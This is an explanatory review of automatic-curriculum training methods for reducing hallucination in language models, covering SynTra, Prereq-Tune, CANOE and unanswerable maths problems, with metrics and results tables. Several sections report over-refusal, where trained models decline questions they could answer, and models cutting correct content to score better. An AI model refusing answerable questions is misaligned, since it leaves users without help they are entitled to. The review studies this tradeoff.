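# Automatic Curricula for Reducing Hallucination in Language Models

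## Hallucination, abstention and automatic curricula

A language model writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. When a user asks for the birthday of somebody who isn't famous, the model can give the right date, give a wrong one, or decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

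Each of those dates is a hallucination, a statement presented as fact that is false or that the source supplied to the model does not support. (Some writers prefer "confabulation".) Abstention is declining to answer because the answer is unknown or cannot be determined, and it would have been the better outcome here. Declining is worse when the model would have answered correctly, which is called over-refusal.

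An automatic curriculum is a training programme in which an algorithm generates, selects, orders or re-scores the practice tasks, usually based on the model's performance. Several research groups now use such curricula to reduce hallucination in language models. The main difficulty is doing this without making the models refuse too often.

### Three kinds of hallucination

The birthday error is a failure of recall, in which the model had only its training to draw on and produced a false fact. In a faithfulness hallucination, the model misrepresents a document that the user has supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article said that the regulator approved it in 2019. The output is judged against the document, even if the document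 is false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) imagines a document which states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. A model that is asked where the Games took place according to the document and answers "Paris" is hallucinating, although the Games did take place in Paris.

A model can also reach a wrong conclusion from correct evidence through faulty reasoning, by applying an invalid rule or misreading an intermediate result. *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2024) calls this reasoning hallucination.

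Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly, excluding plain factual error. If a model whose training data ends in 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, they regard the answer as out of date because it matches its training data. Under the wider definition, the answer is a hallucination because it is false and presented as fact.

Because the causes differ, a remedy for one kind of hallucination can leave the others unchanged. Teaching a model to decline questions about obscure birthdays prevents false dates, but as Bang and colleagues point out, it adds no knowledge, and there is no obvious reason it would make the model stick to a document. Reasoning errors accumulate across steps. If each step of a solution is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a twenty-step solution is entirely right only about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

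Test scores partly fit this picture. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measured recall from memory and faithfulness to a document separately. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on recall and 36.2% on faithfulness, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 62.1%. Claude declined more of the recall questions, but that explains little of the recall gap, since on the questions each model attempted, o3 still scored 58.2% and Claude 35.5%. The two companies built their models differently in many ways, so these scores show only that one model can be better at recall while another is better at faithfulness.

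Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Two Birds with One Stone*. They trained three models of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on one ability and then measured another. They used PDTB, a test of how well a model follows the links between parts of a text, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Training DeepSeek's 7B model on PDTB cut its combined score for truth and informativeness on TruthfulQA from 59.5 to 46.8, and training it on TruthfulQA cut its PDTB score from 15.1 to 3.5. The other two models' scores moved in the same directions. PDTB is a loose stand-in for faithfulness, so the result is only suggestive.

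### Counting the answers

On a test where each question has one correct answer, accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, the error rate is the share it answers wrongly, and the abstention rate is the share it declines to answer. The three sum to 100%. Precision is the share of answered questions that the model gets right, which equals accuracy divided by (100% minus the abstention rate).

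Here is an invented starting model and three invented successors:

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50/90 = 56% |
| Withholds half its answers at random | 25 | 55 | 20 | 25/45 = 56% |
| Withholds mostly wrong answers | 45 | 35 | 20 | 45/65 = 69% |
| Has learned more facts | 70 | 10 | 20 | 70/90 = 78% |

All three successors have halved their errors, so researchers could truthfully report "50% fewer hallucinations" for any of them. But the model that withholds answers at random has learned nothing, as its unchanged precision shows, and it now gives 25 fewer correct answers. Precision can mislead too, since a model that answers a single question and gets it right scores 100%. Readers need at least both accuracy and the error rate.

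These numbers alone don't measure over-refusal, which depends on what the model would have answered if it hadn't refused. Researchers usually estimate that by sampling several answers to each question. A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer from those it can't.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a real example close to the invented case. It compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Precision therefore rose from about 24% to 46%, so the newer model's abstentions were far from random. The older model still looks slightly better on accuracy alone, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*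 (2026) that scoring models this way encourages guessing.

Terms vary from paper to paper. Cheng and colleagues call precision "attempted accuracy" and the abstention rate "hedging rate". Zhao and colleagues divide errors by answered questions only, so by their definition the hypothetical starting model and the one that withholds answers at random would both have an error rate of 44%.

Counting abstention separately also resolves an apparent contradiction about whether hallucination can be eliminated. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove that it cannot be eliminated in a general problem solver. They list all the models in some family alongside all possible inputs, then define the correct answer to the nth input as something other than the nth model's output, so every model on the list is wrong on at least one input. But they count any output other than the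 one correct answer as hallucination, including "I don't know". OpenAI denies in its post that hallucination is inevitable, because models can abstain. Both positions are right under their own definitions. A model that declines every question never hallucinates but is useless, so the practical measure is how many correct answers a model loses for each error it avoids.

### The parts of an automatic curriculum

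The idea of training a machine on easy examples before hard ones goes back at least to the 1980s. The standard reference is Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), *Curriculum Learning*, which starts from the observation that humans and animals learn better from organised examples than from randomly ordered ones. Bengio and colleagues hypothesised that a good order would speed up training and help it reach a better solution where many mediocre ones are available. Someone still had to decide what counts as easy and when to move on, whereas an automatic curriculum leaves those decisions to an algorithm.

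An automatic curriculum usually starts with a task generator, the program or model that writes the training tasks. It may be a template that fills in names and numbers, or a language model that writes questions about a document. Some curricula use an existing dataset instead.

The common way to estimate difficulty is to let the model try each question several times and count the failures. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes sampling 20 answers per question from the model before training and sorting the questions by error rate into four groups, from trivial to hard. *AdaCuRL* (2025) uses five samples because sampling from a large dataset takes a lot of compute. Fewer samples make the estimate less precise. For a question that the model gets wrong half the time, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 samples and 22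 with five.

A rule then uses the estimate to adjust training. *AdaCuRL* tracks the model's average score during training and introduces harder problems as it rises. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of problem category as a multi-armed bandit, with the model's current rate of learning as the reward, and draws more problems from categories where that rate is high. Zhao and colleagues keep the same questions but change how answers are scored. "I don't know" earns credit only after a certain number of reasoning steps, and the algorithm adjusts that number between rounds.

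Finally, the grader is the rule, model or person that decides whether an answer is correct or supported. Training treats the grader's judgments as true even when they are wrong.

The word "curriculum" has at least three meanings in this literature: a fixed dataset that an algorithm generates once and the model sees in random order, a dataset sorted from easy to hard before training, or a programme that adapts to the model as it learns. Good results from one kind of curriculum are not evidence for the others. Only an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method and keeps the rest, can separate the effects of generation, ordering and adaptation. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (Ding and Ye, 2026) compared different data orders on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B with the same training budget. Easy-to-hard order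 beat random order on Sudoku (20.5% against 16.4% accuracy) but did worse on programming (58.0% against 60.7%).

### Four ways to train on the tasks

A curriculum supplies tasks and scores. Something else has to turn them into changes in the model, and four methods recur in this literature.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. The trainer supplies questions with finished answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make each successive word of those answers more probable. To teach abstention, the trainer writes "I don't know" as the answer to questions the model gets wrong. When the answers contain facts new to the model, however, SFT can make it miss questions it used to get right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that this loss is about 15 percentage points, but only about 2 if the trainer freezes some of the parameters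 or keeps the model close to its own earlier outputs.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. The usual version, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. It minimises −log σ(β(a − b)), where a is the rise in the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the frozen copy, b is the same quantity for the rejected answer, σ is a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training holds the model to the copy. Minimising this raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The formula has no term for truth, so if people preferred an answer for its style, the model learns style. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that standard DPO raised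 the hallucination rate of Llama-3.2-1B on one test from 11% to 15%, while a variant that accounts for factuality lowered it.

In expert iteration, the model generates its own training data. It samples several answers to each question, the grader selects the good ones, the trainer fine-tunes the model on them, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Zhao and colleagues ran a plain version on Llama-3.1-8B. On Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles, accuracy reached 71%, compared with 52% for SFT alone. Neither model abstained, so errors fell by the same 19 points. The weakness of the method is that questions the model never answers correctly add no training data.

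Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to increase a numerical reward. The model produces a group of answers, called rollouts, to one question, and the grader gives each a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, and limits the size of each step. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6, whether it is "I don't know" or a made-up date. This is consistent with the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which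 concludes from several studies that reinforcement learning makes models abstain less.

If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is the main mechanical reason difficulty matters in GRPO, since questions that are far too easy or far too hard waste computation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) therefore describes a curriculum as an indirect form of exploration, which changes the problems the model meets but not how it tries out answers.

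Developers often use these methods in sequence, and the combination seems to matter. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested factual recall in models trained mainly on mathematics, logic and code. DeepSeek-R1, which went through SFT and then reinforcement learning, scored 79.0% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, against 76.8% for the related DeepSeek-V3. DAPO-Qwen-32B, which had reinforcement learning only, scored 58.5%, against 64.1% for the model it started from. These released models differ in more than their training sequence, and the 2026 survey cites other work in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after SFT.

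### The views and what divides them

Researchers who train models on generated tasks disagree about what makes the training effective. Some hold that practice on artificial tasks carries over to real ones, so the main requirement is a good task generator. Others think a model learns to abstain only if its training includes questions without answers. Zhao and colleagues are among those who want training to stay at the limit of the model's ability as that limit changes. Still others think the tasks matter less than the reward, meaning how many points a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention each earn. Advocates of self-play want one model, or two copies of it, to set the tasks as well as solve them, so that the supply of harder tasks doesn't depend on people. One method can combine several of these ideas, which makes it difficult to tell which of them produced its results.

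Experiments can address much of the disagreement by testing whether adapting or ordering the tasks helps more than training on the same tasks alone, and whether the gains extend to subjects, formats and kinds of question absent from training. They also need to measure how far lowering the error rate reduces correct answers and detail or increases computing, as it may do. All of these tests depend on graders judging factuality well enough for the reported differences to be meaningful.

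## The view that practice on artificial tasks carries over to real ones

In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) argue for training a model on an artificial task in which a program can detect every fabrication, then using it on real documents. Fabrications are harder to detect in real tasks. In their example, a model summarises a meeting and mentions a "fixed liability response". To catch the error, a checker has to notice that the phrase is worth looking up, then work out that nobody at the meeting used it. Simple programs struggle with both steps. People and large models do better, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong, and training requires checking many thousands of outputs.

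The argument is strongest if fabrication is a general tendency. A model that adds a missing name to a list and a model that adds a drug to a clinical note may both be producing plausible text without checking it against the source text. If the cause is the same, practice on lists should also reduce fabrication in clinical notes, and list tasks can be graded exactly and generated in unlimited numbers.

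### SynTra and the list of names

Jones and colleagues' method, SynTra (from "synthetic transfer"), uses one task. The prompt contains a list of 100 random names, and the model must give, in order of appearance, the first five whose first name starts with a given letter. Any name in the answer that isn't on the list is a hallucination.

Jones and colleagues set two requirements for such a task. The model must hallucinate on it often, since otherwise there is nothing to learn, and a program must be able to detect the hallucinations easily. They tested two 13-billion-parameter models from 2023, Vicuna and Orca. Both gave the exact right answer less than 1% of the time and kept to names on the list less than 17% of the time, so the task qualified. Two earlier candidates did not work. When asked to interleave the words of two sentences, for instance, the models often just joined the sentences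 end to end, which is an error but not really a fabrication. In effect, the errors must also resemble the ones the trainer wants to remove.

A program then generated 100,000 examples. The main version of SynTra keeps the model's weights fixed and trains an addition to the system message, the standing instructions that precede every user's request. Words can't be adjusted gradually, so the researchers appended ten artificial "words", each a list of 5,120 numbers in the model's internal format, and adjusted those 51,200 numbers. They hoped that a learned instruction would transfer better than changes to the whole network. For comparison, they also trained all the weights.

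The quantity that training minimises is

α · L(names) + (1 − α) · L(reference).

The first term is low when the model gives a high probability to the one correct list. The second is meant to preserve normal behaviour, and measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from the original model's on ordinary reading-comprehension questions. The mixed runs set α to 0.5 and used 50,000 examples of each kind.

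The real tasks were answering web queries from ten retrieved passages, answering questions about meeting transcripts, and writing clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4 scored each output from 0 to 10 on how well the source supported it, and anything below 10 counted as a hallucination. The original models already had an instruction to use only the provided context, so any gain was in addition to the effect of that instruction. The table gives the percentage of outputs with a hallucination.

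| Model | Part trained | Training data | Web answers | Meetings | Clinical notes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | None | None | 12.2 | 18.1 | 47.0 | 25.8 |
| Orca | System message | Names | 9.9 | 16.2 | 44.8 | 23.6 |
| Orca | System message | Names and reference | 10.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 18.3 |
| Orca | All weights | Names | 23.7 | 24.8 | 45.4 | 31.3 |
| Orca | All weights | Names and reference | 19.6 | 28.0 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
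| Vicuna | None | None | 26.2 | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna | System message | Names | 26.2 | 35.7 | 83.1 | 48.3 |
| Vicuna | System message | Names and reference | 24.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |
| Vicuna | All weights | Names | 51.3 | 56.9 | 66.3 | 58.2 |
| Vicuna | All weights | Names and reference | 21.1 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 33.7 |

With the full method, Orca's average hallucination rate fell from 25.8% to 18.3%. About four fifths of that drop came from the clinical notes, which, at 207 examples, were the smallest of the three test sets. The declines on the other two tasks, 1.7 and 2.3 points, could be due to chance, given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points on each rate. Vicuna's average fell by only 2.5 points, and its rate on meetings rose from 31.4% to 33.3%. Its largest improvement, 7.9 points on clinical notes, is less than twice the standard error of about 5. So SynTra clearly succeeded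 only with Orca on clinical notes. Jones and colleagues chose their training settings using Orca alone, which may partly explain why Orca improved more than Vicuna.

Training all the weights worked better on the names task and usually worse on real documents. It raised Orca's average to about 31%, and Vicuna's to 58.2% when the training data was only names.

### Why the practice sometimes backfired

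Jones and colleagues suspect that the models picked up accidental features of the names task. A correct answer to that task is a single comma-separated line, so a model can learn to associate starting a new line with wrong answers. On a real task, it might then write "The items are:" and stop to avoid starting a new line.

Their measurements fit this account for Vicuna but not for Orca. Before training, 30.7% of Vicuna's outputs contained a line break. Training all its weights on names cut that to 7.7%, and adding the reference data restored it to 29.9% while the hallucination rate dropped from 58.2% to 33.7%. The share of Orca's outputs with line breaks fell from 35.2% to 5.7% and recovered to 28.5% with reference data, but its hallucination rate stayed at about 31%. Jones and colleagues offer line breaks only as an accidental feature that is easy to count. Other such features may have affected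 the results, but Jones and colleagues did not identify what went wrong with Orca.

To check whether the models were just saying less, Jones and colleagues counted the medical terms and quantities in each clinical note that appeared in the conversation (grounded) and those that did not (ungrounded). With the full method, Orca's ungrounded terms fell by 19% and its grounded terms by only 1.4%. For Vicuna, the published table gives falls of 32% and 15%, so part of its improvement came from leaving things out. The most extreme case was Vicuna with all its weights trained on the names task. Its grounded terms fell from 17.6 per note to 0.2, and GPT-4 still found hallucinations in two thirds of its notes.

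### Prereq-Tune and the invented people

SynTra concerns text that the model can see. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies artificial practice to facts recalled from memory. It starts from a problem with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Suppose a training example asks when John Estes was born and gives the answer 1987. A model that has never come across Estes can't learn from this example to consult its memory, but it can learn to answer such questions about unfamiliar people with a plausible year.

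Their method, Prereq-Tune, supplies the missing knowledge first. It relies on LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of extra parameters while the original weights stay fixed, so that a trainer can attach or detach the extra set at will. The procedure has three steps:

1. The trainer teaches the model the facts behind the training answers, storing them in a "knowledge" LoRA. Each fact appears in 15 paraphrases, so that the model learns the fact and not one wording of it.
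2. With the knowledge LoRA attached and frozen, the trainer teaches the model to write biographies or answer questions. A second LoRA, for the skill, absorbs these changes.
3. The trainer removes the knowledge LoRA and keeps the skill. The hope is that the model will now draw on its original knowledge in the way it drew on the removed facts.

All the biographies in the training data are of fictitious people. GPT-4 wrote 397 of these biographies, modeled on real ones from Wikipedia, and the researchers discarded any name with a Wikipedia entry. Because the people are fictitious, the trainer can control exactly what the model knows. Removing a LoRA also removes the made-up facts it stores, whereas a real fact might also be stored elsewhere in the model.

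It also makes a stricter exercise possible. In one version of the knowledge, the model knows only the birth year of the fictitious Avery Linwood, and in another only the birthplace. The request for a biography is the same in both, but the correct answer contains only what the attached LoRA holds. Writing θ for the original model, Kᵢ for the i-th knowledge LoRA and S for the skill LoRA, training looks for the S that minimises

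Σᵢ L(θ + Kᵢ + S; Dᵢ),

where Dᵢ is the set of answers that match version i. No memorised biography can satisfy every version, so the skill has to depend on whatever knowledge is present.

A swap test suggests that the practice does carry over. Liu and colleagues built two new knowledge LoRAs with conflicting facts about people who were not in the skill LoRA's training data. In one, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist, and in the other an architect. Whichever one was attached, the model's answers matched it 95% of the time. With neither attached, its answers matched the two versions 16% and 5% of the time, about the same as a model never trained on fictitious data.

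In the main test, Llama-3-8B wrote biographies of 183 real people. A grading program split each biography into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues call the share of correct claims accuracy, although it is a form of precision. The last two columns below are estimates obtained by multiplying the averages.

| Training | Correct claims (%) | Claims per biography | Correct, approx. | Wrong, approx. |
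|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, real people | 32.7 | 20.8 | 6.8 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, well-known people only | 41.2 | 15.4 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, invented people | 15.4 | 20.6 | 3.2 | 17.4 |
| Prereq-Tune, invented people | 45.3 | 16.0 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

Prereq-Tune removed about five wrong claims per biography without losing correct ones. Fine-tuning on the same invented people without the first step gave the worst results, so the benefit can't come from the invented data alone. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's paraphrases of real biographies reached only 34.8%, which makes it unlikely that the model was just picking up GPT-4's style. Dropping weaker examples is a serious alternative, though, since training only on people with popular Wikipedia pages achieved most of the improvement without any fictitious data.

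The gains varied a lot between tasks. The share of correct claims rose from 69.9% to 74.4% in descriptions of diseases and medicines, with almost no change in length. The same training on the larger Qwen2.5 14B raised the share in biographies from 25.9% to 39.2%. The training also carried over between subjects, as a model trained on invented medical topics wrote biographies with 44.1% of claims correct. Short questions improved only slightly. Accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about single facts, went from 46.4% to 47.9%. On HotpotQA, where answers need several steps, it went from 61.8% to 65.0% for questions that compare two things and from 26.0% to 26.2% for questions that link a chain of facts.

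Those short-question results come from training on a mix of real and invented data. Invented data alone was enough for writing biographies but not for the multi-step questions in HotpotQA, where Prereq-Tune scored 58.0% and 20.9% on the two question types, worse than ordinary fine-tuning on real examples.

Liu and colleagues also tried teaching abstention by leaving some invented facts out of the knowledge LoRA and making "I don't know" the correct answer to questions about them. The model then refused 33.6% of the questions it knew, compared with 35.5% after training on real unknown questions. Its abstention rate on unknown questions was almost the same with both methods, at about 85%.

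The method has practical limits too. More than half the claims in the biographies were still wrong, and the results seem sensitive to how the knowledge is formatted. The researchers stored each version of the knowledge twice, once as separate statements and once as short passages, which meant training ten knowledge LoRAs for the biography task. With only one of the two formats, the share of correct claims dropped to about 39%, below the result from training on well-known people only. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) likewise reports that LoRAs store knowledge better when the training data combines several formats.

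### Do unfamiliar facts cause the fabrication?

Prereq-Tune assumes that training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Qwen3-4B in *Stick to What You Know*. They split the answers in a fine-tuning dataset into individual claims and asked the model five differently worded questions about each claim before fine-tuning. They counted a claim as known if the model's answers agreed with it on at least two questions and contradicted it on at most two. They then built three training sets from the same prompts, with factual claims that were all known, half known and half unknown, or all unknown.

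In biographies of 500 people, 51.8% of the claims made by the model trained only on known claims were supported, compared with 39.5% and 39.1% for the other two models. This supports the premise, but halving the unknown material made almost no difference, and only removing all of it helped. The mechanism also looks like the one Liu and colleagues describe. All three training sets contained the same 302 refusals, but the model trained only on known claims refused 214 of the 500 requests, while the others refused 13 and 4. Training on unknown claims apparently teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. The known-only model also produced far fewer supported claims in total, 2,679 against 4,268 for the half-known mix, so much of its improvement came from refusing to answer.

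*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* proposes a different mechanism, in which new facts damage the storage of similar old ones. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of invented places, some with names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others with random codes as names. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places that the model had known fell by 39 points with the lifelike names and by at most 4 with the codes. If the harm came from a learned habit of guessing, both kinds of name should have caused it. With 10,000 facts, and names blended with codes in different proportions, the loss grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the resemblance to real names increased.

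The two accounts are compatible because they concern different errors. Becker and colleagues mostly observed whether a model answered or declined questions about people it had learned little about, while the experiment with place names counted questions that the model used to answer correctly. Prereq-Tune could help with both. Its invented people have lifelike names, so training on them ought to disturb real knowledge, but the trainer discards the LoRA that stores the invented facts. Consistent with this, when Liu and colleagues trained a single LoRA on the facts and the skill together, accuracy on PopQA fell to 40.7%, well below ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest forgetting as a possible reason. None of their experiments shows how much of Prereq-Tune's benefit comes from preventing guesses and how much from protecting existing knowledge.

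### A successor that uses false passages

No independent replication of either method seems to have appeared. *Finetune-RAG* (2025) describes SynTra as related work, and Becker and colleagues mention Prereq-Tune as an alternative but don't test it. The closest thing to a successor is CANOE, which Si, Zhao and colleagues designed to keep models faithful to a supplied text (*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, 2025).

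CANOE starts from facts in Wikidata, a public database, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. GPT-4o writes a passage and a question around each fact, with the object as the answer, so a program can grade responses by exact match. In half of the 10,000 examples the passage is deliberately false, so a model that answers from memory gets the question wrong and earns no reward. The rest include plain passages, multi-step questions, and shuffled sets of passages in which only one is relevant.

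Si and colleagues first trained with ordinary GRPO and a reward for correct short answers. The models learned to copy phrases from the passage and lost the ability to write at length. On long-form tasks, GPT-4o's quality rating for Llama-3-8B fell from 64.3 to 23.5. The final method therefore requires both a long answer and a short one. To grade the long answer, the program gives it to the model in place of the passage and checks whether the model can still find the correct short answer. A third reward covers formatting.

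With this change, practice on short questions did carry over. For Llama-3-8B, the share of news summaries with no unsupported statement rose from 64.2% to 74.4%, and the same share for long answers rose from 58.5% to 64.9%. Accuracy on FaithEval, a multiple-choice test with false passages, rose from 52.0% to 74.6%. A similarly sized gain on another test, ConFiQA, is weaker evidence of transfer because Si and colleagues took their training relations from the researchers who built that test.

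Supervised fine-tuning on the same 10,000 examples lowered the scores on all three long-form tasks, with news summaries falling to 62.2%. That resembles what happened to Orca when Jones and colleagues trained all its weights. But CANOE also trains the model's weights, so leaving them unchanged can't be a general requirement for success. The same artificial questions helped or harmed performance depending on the training method and the reward.

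### Which property of the task makes it transfer?

The main objection to this approach is that nobody has identified what makes practice on an artificial task improve performance on real ones. Jones and colleagues concede in their discussion that "we do not know what properties causally reduce hallucination". They tried only one task in full, and it differs from the tasks they rejected in many ways. Orca might have learned to check its source, to search a long text more carefully, or to write more cautiously. Without knowing which, a developer can't predict whether a new task will help and has to test each one on real documents. Grading those tests is expensive, and artificial tasks were meant to avoid that expense.

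One plausible reason the practice carries over is that a likely-sounding guess gets little or no reward in any of the three methods. The names are random in one, the correct biography of Avery Linwood changes with the attached knowledge in another, and half of CANOE's passages contradict common knowledge. Si and colleagues came closest to testing this when they replaced the false passages with the same number of true ones. Average accuracy on short answers dropped from 73.1% to 67.8%, and the share of fully supported long outputs dropped from 74.6% to 69.7%. Both figures remained above those of the untrained model, 51.9% and 66.6%, so the false passages account for a quarter of the gain on short answers and more than half on long ones. Replacing the multi-step questions or the shuffled passages also lowered scores by a few points each, which suggests that no single property explains the whole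 gain.

Jones and colleagues reply that hallucination on the names task and on real tasks probably has overlapping mechanisms, since the learned system message transfers. They leave the properties themselves to later research, and expect further gains from searching for better tasks, training on several at once or designing one for each real use. It is reasonable to infer the overlap from Orca's results on clinical notes, but harder to infer it from Vicuna's results, because Vicuna had the same practice and did not improve on meetings.

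## The view that models must be trained on questions without answers

Every question in SynTra's names task and in CANOE has a correct answer, as do nearly all the problems in ordinary training sets for reinforcement learning. Training on them never rewards a model for "I don't know" but sometimes rewards it for guessing. Some researchers conclude that training must include questions the model should decline to answer. A language model can generate many of these by altering answerable questions so that they no longer have answers.

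Some evidence suggests that leaving unanswerable questions out of training does harm. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it was lower even in mathematics and science, which reasoning training concentrates on.

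*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) tested the idea more directly with an ablation on a 3-billion-parameter model. The model declined 68.1% of the unanswerable test questions when its training included unanswerable questions, and 4.4% when it did not. Including them also lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 67.5% to 57.2%. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for questions about supplied documents. Training only on answerable questions gave the closest match to the reference answers, but the rate of unsupported answers was 24.8%, compared with 8.3% for a method that also trains on examples with insufficient evidence.

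*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain. If that is right, training only has to connect that representation to the words "I don't know", and a fairly small number of examples might be enough.

### Spoiling a maths problem

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, built a dataset of such examples called SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math). They started from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems drawn largely from mathematics competitions, and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to make the problems unanswerable. Their instructions listed five ways of doing it:

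| Method | Example in the instructions |
|---|---|
| Delete key information | The length of a charity race disappears, although the donation depends on it |
| Make key information ambiguous | A girl has "more than 20" white pebbles instead of 20 |
| Add an unrealistic condition | A machine produces 30 cans of soda every 0 minutes |
| Ask about an unrelated object | Brittany, Alex and Jamy share some marbles, and the question is how many Johnson has |
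| Delete the question | A problem about two sisters' ages ends with "How?" |

For each problem, o3-mini picked whichever method fit, or declined if none did. It had to avoid giveaway words such as "unspecified" and "missing". It also had to try to solve the new version and, if it succeeded, change the problem again.

In one of the original problems, consecutive positive integers starting with 1 are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the solver has to find the erased number. The answer is 7, because the numbers from 1 to 69 add up to 2,415, and removing 7 leaves 68 numbers with the right average. The spoiled version omits the fact that the set begins with 1. The number 7 still fits, but so does 37 if the set runs from 27 to 44. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A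 model trained on SUM worked out that many combinations give the same average and answered "I don't know".

The model earns 1 point for correctly answering an answerable problem or for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. Song and colleagues trained with PPO, a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. They ran 200 training steps with 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. An algorithm generated the dataset once and the proportion stayed fixed during each run, so SUM is an automatic curriculum only in the loosest sense.

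### Results with a tenth of the problems spoiled

When the training data contained no unanswerable problems, reinforcement learning made the models worse at declining unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions in UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, before training and 8% after. Song and colleagues call this drop the hallucination tax.

The next table compares training on answerable problems alone with training on the 10% mixture. The first three rows give the percentage of unanswerable questions each model declined, and the remaining rows give accuracy on answerable ones.

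| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP (declined) | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| SUM test set (declined) | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| SelfAware (declined) | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| GSM8K (correct) | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| MATH-500 (correct) | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
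| OlympiadBench (correct) | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 23 → 22 | 11 → 9 |
| Minerva (correct) | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 17 | 17 → 19 |
| AMC 2023 (correct) | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

The three larger models went from almost never declining to declining most of the time. The result on SelfAware is surprising because most of that set's questions have nothing to do with mathematics. Accuracy on the answerable sets mostly fell by 0 to 5 points. The larger drops, of up to 10 points, came on the AMC set, where 10 points is only four of 40 questions, but all four models did worse on it. Song and colleagues report only accuracy on the answerable sets, so it is unclear whether the models lost those points by declining or by answering incorrectly.

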